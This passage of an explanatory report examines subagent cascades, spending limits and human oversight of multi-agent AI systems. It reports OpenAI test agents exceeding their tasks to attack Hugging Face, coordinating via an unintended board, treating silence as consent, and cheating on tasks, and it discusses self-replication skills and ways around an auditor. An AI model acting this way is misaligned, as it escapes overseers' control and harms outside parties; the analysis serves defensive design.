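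These results don't establish that GPT-5.6-Sol lacks confidence or that MiniMax-M3 has too much, because Ding and colleagues didn't ask the models how confident they were, and the surrounding software strongly affects the results. When they offered DeepSeek's model three general types of subagent instead of a set of specialists, it delegated on 47.2% of the tasks that warranted it and 9.0% of those that didn't, though its own ability hadn't changed. The GPT-5.6 models also never delegated in the review jobs that Smyth and colleagues ran in OpenAI's own harness.

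The annotators' standard also concerns efficiency rather than whether a task is beyond one agent. They looked for work that could run in parallel or would fill the main agent's context window. When DeepSeek's model received the annotators' plan for each task, it finished in fewer steps than when it worked alone, but succeeded about equally often.

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of an agent relying too much on itself. The study's orchestrators answered factual questions without web search, but could pass each question to a subagent that had it. When delegation was optional, they answered 21% of the questions from memory. One gave the wrong year and author for a novel, although the same model found the right year when it had to delegate.

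Orchestrators in the same experiment also made the opposite error, sending a question out again straight after a subagent had answered it correctly. They did this with 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% of correct answers about facts too recent for the models to have learned in training.

Better decisions about when to delegate would have solved only part of the problem. On the questions about recent facts, orchestrators were right 64% of the time when they could choose whether to delegate and 66% when they had to. A single agent that could search for itself was right 75% of the time. Stojanovska and colleagues found that orchestrators often distorted the question as they passed it on, so an agent could correctly judge that a task was beyond it and still get the wrong answer. Asked about a new novel called *The Night We Met*, GPT-5 asked its subagent for the release date of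 a song with the same name.

None of these experiments measured both an agent's confidence and its decisions to create other agents. Barkan and colleagues measured confidence and a decision that depended on it, but the models couldn't create helpers. Ding and colleagues measured delegation but not confidence, as did Stojanovska and colleagues. A researcher could measure both by asking an agent to estimate its chances of success with and without a helper, recording what it chooses, and then running the task both ways. With enough tasks, that would show whether overconfident agents create too many subagents, too few, or the wrong ones.

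## How can the number of agents run out of control?

An agent that creates too few subagents does a worse job or runs out of tokens. But if agents tend to create slightly too many, and those subagents can create their own, the error repeats in every generation.

### Why a depth limit doesn't limit the cost

Suppose every agent starts *b* others, and this continues down to depth *d*, with the first agent at depth 0. The generations then contain 1, *b*, *b*², and so on up to *b*<sup>*d*</sup> agents. Multiplying the total *N* by *b* and subtracting *N* cancels every term except the first and the last, which gives

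$$N = 1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = \frac{b^{d+1}-1}{b-1}$$

With five children per agent and a depth of three, the total is (625 − 1)/4 = 156 agents.

| Children per agent | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 63 |
| 5 | 6 | 31 | 156 | 3,906 |
| 12 | 13 | 157 | 1,885 | 271,453 |
| 20 | 21 | 421 | 8,421 | 3,368,421 |

A limit on depth alone doesn't bound the number of agents, because one agent could still start a thousand subagents at depth one. Limiting how many subagents each agent can start isn't enough either, because a chain in which each agent starts a single successor can go on forever. The two limits together bound the number of agents running at once, but the bound can be far larger than either limit suggests. With a depth limit of three, there can be 15 agents, including the first, if each can start two subagents, and 8,421 if each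 can start 20.

Most of the agents are in the last generation. In the example with 156 agents, 125 are at depth three, where each works from a prompt that has passed through three other agents. Stojanovska and colleagues found that orchestrators often distort a question when they pass it on. Most of the money may therefore go to the agents with the least reliable instructions.

### Small biases and large bills

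Real agents don't all create the same number of subagents. A branching process, which biologists also use to model the growth of populations, allows for this. Each agent creates a random number of children, independently of the others, with an average of *m*. The first agent has *m* children on average, they have *m*² between them, and so on. If *m* is below 1, the expected total is

$$1 + m + m^2 + m^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m}$$

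At *m* = 0.90, a request leads to 10 agents on average, including the first. At *m* = 0.98, it leads to 50. When *m* is 1 or more, the average is infinite, and above 1 there is a chance that growth never stops.

In the simplest example, each agent creates two subagents with probability *p* and otherwise none, so the mean number created is *m* = 2*p*. Let *x* be the chance that the growth eventually stops. It stops if the first agent creates no subagents, or if it creates two and the growth below both of them stops. This gives *x* = (1 − *p*) + *px*², and *x* = (1 − *p*)/*p* when *p* is above one half.

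| Chance of creating two subagents | *m* | Average number of agents | Runs with only one agent | Runs that never stop |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 40% | 0.80 | 5 | 60% | 0% |
| 45% | 0.90 | 10 | 55% | 0% |
| 49% | 0.98 | 50 | 51% | 0% |
| 55% | 1.10 | No finite average | 45% | 18% |
| 60% | 1.20 | No finite average | 40% | 33% |

In practice, a run that "never stops" continues until it reaches a limit, the money runs out or a person intervenes.

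Suppose agents should create two subagents 45% of the time, but they slightly overestimate how useful subagents are and create them 49% of the time. They make the wrong choice in only four out of a hundred decisions, but the average run grows from 10 agents to 50. If each agent costs $2, the average bill rises from $20 to $100.

The bias would also be hard to notice in testing. At 49%, more than half of all runs consist of one agent working alone. About one run in a hundred has more than 1,000 agents, and these runs account for more than half of all agents created. A developer who tries the system twenty times has about a four in five chance of not seeing any of these large runs.

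The model makes two assumptions that may not hold. One is that *m* stays the same in every generation. Subagents usually receive narrower tasks than their parents, so they should have less reason to create subagents of their own, and *m* should fall with each generation. But it may not fall if a subagent has the same tools and much the same instructions as its parent. In the office tasks that Ding and colleagues set, GPT-5.6-Sol created subagents more than 90% of the time, whether or not the task warranted them. If its subagents could also create subagents, did so as often, and created just two each time, *m* would be above 1.8.

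The other assumption is that agents decide independently. Agents that run on the same AI model are likely to make the same mistakes. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this problem monoculture collapse in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. An ambiguous sentence in a shared prompt could raise *m* for every agent in a run at once. Very large runs would then be more common than the mathematical model predicts from the average alone.

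Whether the number of agents keeps growing depends on the subagents' behaviour rather than the first agent's. Anthropic's early research system started 50 subagents for a simple query, which was wasteful, but a single oversized generation ends when its agents finish. Four subagents can become a much bigger problem if each starts more than one helper on average and those helpers do the same.

### How well attested are the reported cases?

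*Boids to Agents* (Crosley, 2026), published on the developer's own website, gives the most detailed first-hand account of a cascade. Crosley asked an agent to look into improving one part of his software. The agent rated its confidence at 0.58, low enough to trigger a procedure that started three research agents. Each of them found further problems and started agents of its own, and some of those started more. After seven minutes, 23 agents were running and the bill had reached $4.80. Crosley ended them by hand.

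His software had a depth limit of three, but the cascade spread sideways and never triggered the limit. All 23 agents agreed that the software needed improving, and none questioned the investigation's scope. The extra agents therefore added cost but no independent view of the main question.

Nobody else has confirmed the account, but its details are plausible and the sums are modest. Crosley also reports that costs were growing by $0.70 a minute, but this is the average over the seven minutes, so we can't tell from it whether the cascade was speeding up when he stopped it.

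Afterwards, Crosley limited each agent to 12 active children. With a depth limit of three, that still allows 1,885 agents at once. If each cost as much as the 23 had on average, the bill would be about $390. The new limit might not have stopped the original cascade, since the first agent started only three others and the rest may each have started fewer than 12. A week later, a different question took three agents, four minutes and $1.40, and Crosley credits the new limit with preventing them from creating more. But three agents are too few to reach a limit of 12 children each, so this run is little evidence that the limit worked.

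The evidence for a larger case is weaker. *Sub-agent calls parent agent in a recursion bomb* (2026), an entry in an online collection of agent failures, describes a code review system whose main agent could start a subagent to examine a single file. The subagents had the same tool and were instructed to call for another review if they needed one, which they always did. At depth 12, there were 4,096 agent calls running at once.

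The entry names no author or company. The number is also exactly 2¹², the size of the twelfth generation if every agent starts two others. Real agents would rarely behave so regularly, so the figure may come from a calculation instead of a count. The cause is still believable, because a developer can easily copy the parent's list of tools to a subagent without removing the one that creates agents.

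Token use can also run out of control without any new agents. In *Why do subagents get stuck in summary loops?*, a discussion on the support forum of the code editor Cursor, a user reports that a single agent got stuck in a search loop and used more than 100 million tokens before the user stopped it. That is more than 160 times the length of the twenty data-protection laws. The user's account is unverified, but a limit on the number of agents would not stop this kind of failure.

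These reports show how cascades and loops can happen, but not how often. People are more likely to write about a dramatic failure than about a subagent that wasted a dollar, and a company may not disclose a costly failure.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) contains their findings.

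From 7 July, OpenAI's researchers launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel, intending each to work alone on its own task. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and by 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files to a shared board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The group grew as more running agents came across the board and as new batches of test agents started on 10 and 11 July.

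People had decided how many agents there would be and had chosen a topology in which no agent had contact with any other. The agents changed that topology while they were running. This was therefore not a cascade of the kind Crosley describes, and a limit on creating subagents wouldn't have prevented it.

The agents also organised themselves into something like a company. Within about ten hours of the first message, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then assigned work to hundreds of others, though no person had made it an orchestrator. METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents it assigned work to often passed work on, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with it. When the attack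 on Hugging Face began, other agents took the lead, so the group didn't depend on a single coordinator.

Agents had no formal power to terminate one another, but persuasion sometimes had the same effect. Some looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to try risky experiments that would produce information for the group. Several of the agents that agreed crashed or ended their own runs as a result.

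The agents made rules for sharing work, using owners, holds and vetoes, but the results were mixed. In one case, an agent waited for a missing colleague, announced a countdown and took over the job only when nobody objected. In another, an agent proposed a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when it received none.

On 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours of a first success. METR found that the agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined because they expected it to help the group.

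The self-organisation was only partly spontaneous. An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for collaboration between agents, according to a passage of the company's report that CyberScoop quotes. OpenAI also acknowledges that agents used an unintended message board during part of that model's training. Other models might not have organised themselves so readily under the same conditions.

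### What the incident implies about limits

Reid and colleagues had warned a year earlier that a group of safe agents isn't necessarily a safe group, even when one organisation controls all of them. The warning applies here because OpenAI controlled the configuration of its agents. But the incident is an imperfect example, because the individual agents weren't safe to begin with. Many were already looking for ways to cheat on their tasks before they discovered one another.

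The number of agents still mattered. METR attributes the scale of the agents' projects partly to tens of thousands of them running at once, and to some having budgets large enough to last for days. With fewer agents or shorter lifetimes, the group would have had fewer potential members and less time to form. So fixing the number of agents doesn't determine how they organise themselves, but it does affect what they can achieve together.

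Most of the group had stopped running before anyone at OpenAI linked it to the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that investigators identified as the attack's most important coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably ended them, but doesn't know why. OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity on 19 July, a week later, so the shutdown was probably not a response to the attack. Staff had also received an earlier warning on 27 June, when an alert led them to a previous test in which agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

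The evidence is much stronger than for the other cases because the investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work and could trace nearly all the messages they sampled to the agents that wrote them. But OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove information that wasn't public. The records were too long for three people to read, so METR relied for much of the analysis on AI agents, which often managed large nested trees of subagents. These agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. The numbers of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the account of why the agents acted as they did.

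### Agents that find their own computers

OpenAI's test agents stopped on 12 July because their models ran on OpenAI's computers. They had gained access to computers elsewhere, but an outside process could still end them on OpenAI's computers. A more severe possibility is that an agent obtains its own computing resources, copies its model to them and starts the copy. The original harness's limits wouldn't apply to the copy, because the agent would have set up a new harness itself.

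The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models for the skills this would require. *RepliBench*, its collection of 86 tasks in 20 groups, covers four of them:

- obtaining money and computing resources;
- copying the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves;
- getting the model to run on another computer;
- keeping it running there for a long time.

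According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 groups of tasks, but by the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were better at obtaining money and computing resources than at installing themselves on a computer and staying there.

These are simplified tasks in a closed environment, and some use simulated banks and cloud providers. In a real attempt, a model would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had an independent 60% chance of completing each of four steps, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI therefore treats the tests as more informative when models fail. A model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but one that passes them all may still be unable to do so.

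AISI concluded that the models it had tested were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions, and it had seen no evidence of models trying to do so unprompted. Both findings concern models released up to October 2025, and newer models have since gone further. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, completed the whole process in an experiment and that their copies repeated it. The experiment doesn't show that a model would try this unprompted or escape notice for long, but it is no longer safe to assume that current models can't replicate.

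A related skill seems to be fairly widespread among larger models. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), five leading models and two open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters each wrote a program that could copy itself and whose copies could do the same. None of the eighteen smaller or compressed models that the researchers ran on their own computers succeeded. One of the successful open-weight models, Qwen3.6 27B, was also among the three that completed the whole process in the other experiment.

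Whether copies would multiply depends on the same average, *m*, as in a cascade of subagents, which here is the number of working copies each copy makes before someone shuts it down. Even with a 13% chance of success per attempt, a copy that could make eight independent attempts would produce slightly more than one successor on average, so the number of copies could keep growing. If people found and stopped each copy after four attempts, the average would be about one half, and the copies would eventually die out. AISI's tests measure some of the skills that raise *m*, but not how quickly people would detect the copies and shut them down.

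## Which limits can be enforced from outside, and who may raise them?

A harness can limit only the agents that run through it, so it cannot control a copy of a model that an agent has installed on another computer. For agents that do run through it, it can limit almost anything it can count. The harder problems are choosing what to count, counting correctly when several agents use resources at once, and deciding who may grant an exception.

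### What each limit counts

| Limit | What the harness counts | When it checks | What it does at the limit | How the limit fails |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Depth | Generations below the first agent | When an agent asks to spawn | Refuses, or withholds the spawning tool | One agent can still start a thousand children |
| Agents at once | Agents now running | When an agent asks to spawn or resume another | Refuses, or puts the request in a queue | New agents can replace finished ones indefinitely |
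| Total agents | Every agent started during the run | When an agent asks to spawn | Refuses for the rest of the run | A single agent can loop without starting another |
| Tokens or money | Spending by all agents in the run | Before each model call | Refuses the call | The exact cost is unknown until the call ends |
| Time | Minutes since the task began | Before each action, or with a timer | Stops the work | Many parallel agents can spend a lot in a few minutes |
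| Lifetime | Time, tasks or tokens since an agent or team started | Before each action, or with a timer | Ends the agent or team, whatever its results | Nearly finished work is lost |

A limit on simultaneous agents can bring all work to a halt if the harness queues requests that exceed it. Suppose the maximum is five, and an orchestrator and four subagents are running. Each subagent requests a helper and waits for it. If the harness queues the requests, no agent can finish, because the helpers can't start until a running agent finishes. If the harness refuses the requests instead, the subagents can continue without helpers.

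Limits on the number of agents also don't prevent overspending by agents that already exist. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) retells a report about a four-agent research system in which two agents reportedly spent eleven days in late 2025 asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill. At that average rate, a $500 spending limit would have stopped them in about three hours.

Repeated attempts may cause overspending more often than delegation does. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 110 reports and requests about agent spending from 21 open-source projects, including 63 confirmed incidents. It attributes 27 of the 110 entries to retry loops and 11 to delegation. Khan searched for such failures, so the collection can't show how common they are, and a second rater often disagreed about the causes. Still, it suggests that a spending limit should be the basic protection,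 supplemented by limits on the number of agents.

An agent can exceed a spending limit because the harness can measure the exact cost of a model call only when the call ends. In one of Ye and Tan's experiments, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the harness stopped it. Stating the budget in the prompt doesn't solve this, because models often exceed tight budgets. A harness can cap the length of each answer, but Khan warns that some providers also charge for hidden reasoning that this cap doesn't cover.

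Time limits have a similar gap. A harness that checks the clock only before each action can't stop a tool call that hangs, so it also needs a timer that can interrupt the call.

Unlike a time limit on the task, a lifetime limit ends the team but lets the task continue. In Ou's plan, a new team then takes over. The harness has to apply the limit to descendants too. If a subagent with a lifetime of 30 minutes starts a helper in minute 29, the helper also has to end at minute 30. Otherwise agents could get around the limit by handing their work to new helpers.

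### Dividing one budget among many agents

A spending limit for each agent doesn't protect the person who pays if every new agent arrives with fresh money. At $10 per agent, a request that leads to 156 agents can cost $1,560. Budget conservation prevents this with a simple rule: what an agent spends plus what it grants its children may not exceed its own grant. If agent *A* has a grant of *B*<sub>*A*</sub>, spends *s*<sub>*A*</sub> itself and gives each child *k* a grant of *B*<sub>*k*</sub>, then

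$$s_A + \sum_k B_k \le B_A$$

In the twenty-laws example, a person might grant the orchestrator $50. The orchestrator gives each of the four subagents $10, keeps $4 for its own work and holds $6 in reserve. A subagent that gives $3 to a helper for the eight hundred pages of annexes has $7 left for itself and any other helpers.

The rule limits the cost of the whole tree, however many generations it has. An agent without children can't spend more than its grant. If each child and its descendants together spend no more than the child's grant, then the parent and all its descendants spend at most the left side of the formula, which is no more than the parent's grant. The same reasoning applies to each generation up to the first agent, so the run can't cost more than $50.

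Conservation also limits the number of agents without anyone having to count them. If every agent costs at least 50 cents, $50 can pay for at most 100.

Tool calls add up across subagents like money, but time doesn't, because four subagents can all use the same ten minutes. Each subagent therefore needs a deadline no later than its parent's. Permissions don't add up either, and a subagent should receive only permissions its parent has.

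Ye and Tan suggest dividing the budget equally, in proportion to the expected difficulty of each part, or according to what the agents request. They would hold back 10–15% and return a finished agent's unused share to a common pool. In their test on 50 research topics, the grants to three agents never exceeded the total. But in the same test, one agent overspent by 16,000 tokens. Even a 15% reserve wouldn't have covered that, because it would have held only 15,000 of the team's 100,000 tokens. So dividing the budget correctly isn't enough if the harness can't keep each agent within its share.

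### When two children spend the same tokens

A correct budget check can still fail when agents work in parallel. Suppose two child agents share a budget with 100,000 tokens left, and each needs to make calls that may use up to 80,000. If both check the balance before either has spent anything, both checks pass, and the agents could together spend 160,000. The harness can prevent this by reserving the tokens before the work starts.

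| Event | The harness only checks | The harness reserves first |
| :- | :- | :- |
| First child asks for 80,000 | Balance is 100,000, so it proceeds | Harness sets aside 80,000, leaving 20,000 |
| Second child asks for 80,000 | Balance is still 100,000, so it proceeds | Harness refuses, since only 20,000 is left |
| Work ends | The children have spent 160,000 | The first child has spent 70,000, so the harness returns 10,000 |

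The harness has to check the balance and subtract the reservation in one indivisible step. Otherwise, the second child could read the old balance before the subtraction. Programmers usually prevent this with a lock, which makes the second request wait until the first is complete.

Khan tested several agents drawing on a shared budget. Without this protection, they overspent in all 30 trials. With each of three correct methods, including an ordinary counter with a lock, they overspent in none. Khan also wrote a budget library in the programming language Rust, whose compiler rejects a program that tries to copy a budget or spend it twice. A correct counter limits spending just as well, but the library protects against a programmer forgetting the lock.

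*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, takes the same approach to each model call. It reserves the most the call could use, then replaces that with the measured amount. It charges the agent and every agent above it in the tree. If the connection fails and the software can't determine how much the call used, it charges the full reservation. This may waste some of the budget, but it avoids spending the same money twice.

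Reservations make parallel work harder because the harness has to reserve enough for the worst case. Khan's default method reserved four to six times what was actually used. If a call uses 10,000 tokens but the harness reserves 50,000, a budget of 100,000 allows only two calls at once, even though it could cover ten. Counting tokens more exactly before each call brought reservations close to actual use, but added about one to two seconds per call.

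### What the budget proof assumes

Most systems check resource use as the agents work. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also checks the plan before any agent starts. It examines the code that needs changing, chooses one of four ways to organize the agents, and confirms that the subagents' grants fit within the orchestrator's. Each grant limits steps, tool calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs.

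The paper proves that the agents' total use can't exceed the first agent's budget, even when agents retry failed work. The proof uses the same generation-by-generation argument as above, and it rests on three stated assumptions:

- Every tool call has a fixed cost.
- Every search of the code ends within a fixed depth, so no run goes on forever.
- An agent has a finite number of possible actions at each step.

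The assumption about cost is the weak one, because the same prompt can produce answers of different lengths. Talluri and colleagues acknowledge that when costs vary, the proof guarantees only that average spending stays within the budget. They add a formula for the maximum chance of a large overrun. With their figures of 50 steps and at most 6,000 tokens per step, that maximum is about 1 in 67,000 for an overrun of 100,000 tokens. For an overrun of 10,000 tokens it is 89%, which is hardly any protection.

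The proof also relies on the tracker never letting an agent exceed its own budget. Talluri and colleagues treat this as a property of their software, but their published procedure checks only whether the budget has already run out, not whether the next call fits. An agent that has used 99,000 of its 100,000 tokens would pass this check, and a 6,000-token call would then take it to 105,000.

An example in the paper shows how easily a plan can leave out the orchestrator's own work. The orchestrator has 30 steps and grants its three subagents 15, 5 and 10. These add up to 30, so the plan satisfies the rule only if the orchestrator takes no steps itself.

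A check before the run can't cover a helper agent that nobody planned, so the harness has to repeat the check whenever an agent asks to create another. The evidence is also thin. Talluri and colleagues ran five multi-step jobs and all of them succeeded, but they used a simplified test setup and left the full software-repair benchmarks for later. Their proof supports their method of dividing a budget, but how much the agents actually use still depends on how the harness handles each call.

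### Lessons from operating systems

Operating systems have long had to control programs that start other programs. A fork bomb is a program that keeps starting copies of itself until the computer becomes unusable. Linux and similar systems can stop it with a process quota, which limits how many programs a user or group of programs can have running at once. When the quota is full, the system returns an error instead of starting another program, but existing programs keep running.

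When Linux runs short of memory and can't free enough, its out-of-memory killer ends a program, chosen mainly by how much memory it uses. The killer doesn't take into account how valuable the program's work is, but an administrator can mark some programs for protection.

A harness that copied this method would end the agent that had used the most tokens, which would often be the orchestrator or the subagent closest to finishing. It would also gain less than Linux does, because it can't recover the tokens an agent has spent the way Linux recovers a program's memory. Refusing new agents early therefore makes more sense than ending running ones late.

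Slowing programs down is a milder option, but the right threshold is hard to find. *TenonAgent* (2026), which describes a system for running agents on computers with too little memory, reports on a Linux setting that slows a program once it passes a memory threshold. A low threshold, such as 400 megabytes, nearly stopped legitimate work such as loading a dataset, while a high one didn't prevent crashes. The system instead controls how fast memory use grows. For agents, the equivalent would be a limit on how many can start per minute, which would give a person more time to notice a cascade.

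*AgentCgroup* (2026) adds two-way communication between the agent and the system that limits its memory. Before each tool call, the agent can state whether it expects to need a lot of memory, and the system adjusts the limit. If the system has to end the call, it tells the agent how much memory the call used and suggests a smaller job. A harness could give similar feedback when it refuses a request for a subagent, so that the orchestrator can change its plan instead of repeating the request.

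### Asking for more before the budget runs out

Under budget conservation, an agent can divide its grant but can't increase it. Only the agent or person that made the grant can add to it, and an agent that does so has to take the addition from its own budget. The overall limit therefore can't rise unless the person or organisation that set it agrees.

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that works roughly this way. A subagent can pause at any point and ask the orchestrator for more steps, different tools, more information or a change to its task. It has to report its progress, say what it needs and include the tool results that support its request. If the orchestrator agrees, the same subagent continues with its history intact. The orchestrator can also end the subagent.

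On two of the three benchmarks, a run had 300 steps in total and could include up to ten subagents, each starting with 30 steps by default. Ten subagents could therefore use the whole budget, so giving one extra steps could leave fewer for the others. The researchers set the total, and neither the subagents nor the orchestrator could raise it.

Feng and colleagues tested the effect of these requests on GAIA2, a benchmark of office-style tasks in which new messages can change what the user needs. The full system completed 55.5% of 128 tasks, compared with 44.5% for the best single agent using the same model as the subagents. When they turned off changes to the step budget but allowed all other requests, the success rate fell by 6.3 points. That is only eight tasks, so chance may explain some of the difference. Turning off changes to the task itself lowered the success rate by 10.2 points.

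One example shows why a bigger budget may not be enough. A subagent had to find the estimate of Greenland's 2020 population that Wikipedia gave on 1 January 2021. After searching and reading pages 26 times, it had found only later figures. It asked for access to old versions of the page, and the orchestrator gave it a tool for running code, instructions for using it and 15 more steps. The subagent found the answer with its next action. Without the new tool, it might have used the extra steps for more fruitless searches.

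The requests also cost money, accounting for about 9% of the cost per task on GAIA2 and 35% on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, when DeepSeek V3.2 ran the subagents. The total cost was still lower than for the two other orchestration systems in that comparison, because the rest of the orchestrator's and subagents' work cost less.

This arrangement depends on the subagent noticing that it needs help, and Lin and colleagues found that models often recognise failure late. Feng and colleagues' harness reduces this problem by showing the subagent how many steps remain. If the subagent runs out without asking for help, the harness pauses it, keeps its work and returns control to the orchestrator, which can still extend the budget if the total allows.

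Only one subagent was active at a time, so subagents never competed for steps. A parallel version would need to reserve steps for each subagent and clearly separate budgets from permissions. Extra steps use a known amount of resources, but a tool for running code or sending e-mail can do harm that no budget measures. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend fixed limits on what an orchestrator may authorise, with people overseeing consequential actions.

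### An auditor the agents can't change

One proposal would send every structural decision through an auditor. Agents could change their structure only by spawning, merging or deleting agents, and each operation would use some of a limited budget. The auditor would check each request against fixed rules and record it in a log whose entries nobody could remove. It wouldn't judge which structure suits the task, and no agent could change the auditor.

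The proposal comes from an online discussion and isn't backed by a working system or experiment, though parts of it resemble existing software. Claude Code already blocks attempts to spawn agents above its limits, and OpenHands records every delegation. The auditor would combine these functions in a single-purpose component, which could be small enough for people to inspect thoroughly. Inspecting a whole harness that thoroughly is much harder.

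An auditor of this kind would have missed how the agents in the Hugging Face incident organised themselves, because they did it through messages. To detect that, the auditor would have to control communication and access to outside computers as well. It also could not tell from a request to merge two subagents whether their replacement would keep one subagent's doubt about a law's official text.

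The auditor also can't be unchangeable in practice, because someone must be able to correct errors and adapt its rules. If an agent could use that person's account, or had administrator access to the computer that runs the auditor, it could change the rules despite the design. Running the auditor on a separate computer with separate credentials would protect it better than instructing agents to leave it alone.

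### When should a person approve?

Asking a person to approve every new agent is practical when an orchestrator creates four, but not when it creates 300. At 20 seconds each, 300 approvals would take 100 minutes, and most of the requests would look alike. After many harmless requests, people tend to approve the next one without reading it, which is known as approval fatigue. Hospital staff can similarly stop responding to alarms because so many are false.

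Experience does little to correct the habit of approving everything, because if only one request in 300 is harmful, a person who does this makes the right decision 99.7% of the time. The log still records each approval, so an organisation may believe that a person is checking each agent when nobody is.

It would be better to ask less often, at points where the answer matters. Montes (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems Should Be Evaluated for Structural Governability*, argues in a position paper that people must be able to see and redirect what agents do before they make irreversible commitments. An approval step that comes after the decisive action offers little control. For structural decisions, this suggests asking a person in a few situations:

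- before a large run starts, with its purpose, maximum cost and permissions in one request;
- before anyone raises the overall budget or lifetime limit;
- before a subagent receives a permission that the original task didn't include;
- before an action that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

The person also needs enough information to refuse. A request for "$20 more" is hard to judge, but the person can make an informed choice if the request lists 16 finished laws, four unfinished ones and the expected cost of each. If the person doesn't answer, the limit should stay in force, so that agents can't treat silence as consent, as one did in the Hugging Face incident.

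Official guidance takes a similar approach. Singapore's framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, asks organisations to restrict agents' autonomy and access in advance and to define important checkpoints that require a person's approval. The European Union's AI Act isn't specific to agents, but it requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to halt it in a safe state and be aware of the human tendency to rely too much on its output. Neither requires a person to approve every subagent.

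The person who can approve a higher limit may not be the person whom the decision affects. Montes notes that a company may fully control a system that its users can hardly influence. If a company pays for an agent that works with a customer's files, the company can reasonably raise the agent's spending limit, but permission to delete the files should come from the customer.

### Limits that end good work

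The main objection to hard limits is that they stop useful and useless work alike. A hard limit stops an agent that is one call away from an answer just as it stops an agent stuck in a loop, because both have used up their budgets.

Ye and Tan's results suggest that limits can reduce the number of problems agents solve. They gave 70 programming problems to a pair of agents, one that wrote code and one that tested it. With no token limit and up to six rounds, the agents used an average of 34,606 tokens and solved 42 problems. With a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds, they used an average of 3,461 tokens and solved 37. The difference of five problems isn't statistically significant, but the experiment is too small to rule out a real loss.

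The token limit itself can't have caused the loss, because the limited runs varied so little that none can have used more than about 30,000 tokens. The savings must have come from the limits on rounds and model calls, and from prompts that told the agents how much they had left. Without limits, a few very long runs accounted for much of the spending, which an average doesn't show. A token limit high enough to affect only those runs might have saved much of the money.

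Short time limits caused clearer problems. On 50 logic puzzles, agents with 30 seconds ran out of time on 26% and solved 70%. Agents with 90 seconds ran out of time on 10% and solved 86%. The 90-second agents were also allowed to reason more, so the time limit may not account for the whole difference.

Limits can also help an agent finish its work. In another of Ye and Tan's tests, an agent without limits kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted it. With a limit on rounds and a clear standard for when the draft was good enough, the agent finished the same task.

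A warning lets an agent finish in an orderly way. Ye and Tan suggest warning it when it has used 80% of whichever limit is closest. A subagent with $10 would then have $2 left to complete its work and report. Even a short report can be expensive, because the model has to process its context window again. A subagent that has read five laws may need to process 150,000 tokens to write a report of 1,500. The harness should therefore set aside enough money for the report and prevent the agent from spending it on anything else.

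A separate reserve helps when the original estimate was too low. In the $50 example, the orchestrator can give $6 to a subagent that has good evidence it is nearly finished. But if all four subagents each need $3 more, the reserve can't cover them, and the orchestrator has to choose among them or ask the person for more.

Saved state reduces the loss when an agent has to stop without warning. Saving too rarely risks losing a lot of work, but saving too often takes time away from the task. If each save takes *c* minutes, the agent saves every *T* minutes, and unexpected stops occur once every *M* minutes on average, the share of time lost is roughly

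$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}$$

The first part is the time spent saving. The second is the work lost in a stop, which on average destroys half an interval. The total is lowest when

$$T = \sqrt{2cM}$$

If saving takes one minute and an unexpected stop occurs every 200 minutes, the best interval is 20 minutes, with a loss of about 10%. Saving every hour would raise the loss to about 17%, and every five minutes to about 21%.

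The choice of what the harness saves matters as much as how often it saves. In the software-repair version of Feng and colleagues' system, the orchestrator can replace a subagent with a new one that keeps the changed code but not the old conversation. This approach suits a lifetime limit meant to remove an agent's accumulated assumptions. The new agent can test the code, although it may repeat experiments that already failed. A summary of those failures would save time but could pass on the old agent's mistakes.

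Saving state can't undo an e-mail or a payment, so an agent needs to stop before such actions if its budget may not cover the steps that follow. If the work can wait, reaching a limit can pause it instead of ending it. The person can then look at the laws the subagents have finished, see what is missing, and decide whether the rest is worth another $10.

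## Does choosing the structure from outside give better results?

Something outside a group of agents can choose the group's structure as well as limit the resources it uses. It can decide, for example, whether the group should be one agent, four in parallel, or a planner with two critics. Researchers have built scoring rules, optimisers, trained designers and supervisors to make this choice, and in their own tests these systems usually matched or beat the alternatives, often at lower cost. But the alternatives were mostly single agents or teams that people had designed in advance, and hardly ever agents that could choose their own structure. The results are therefore good evidence that the structure should fit the task, but much weaker evidence about who should choose it.

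### Which tasks gain from several agents?

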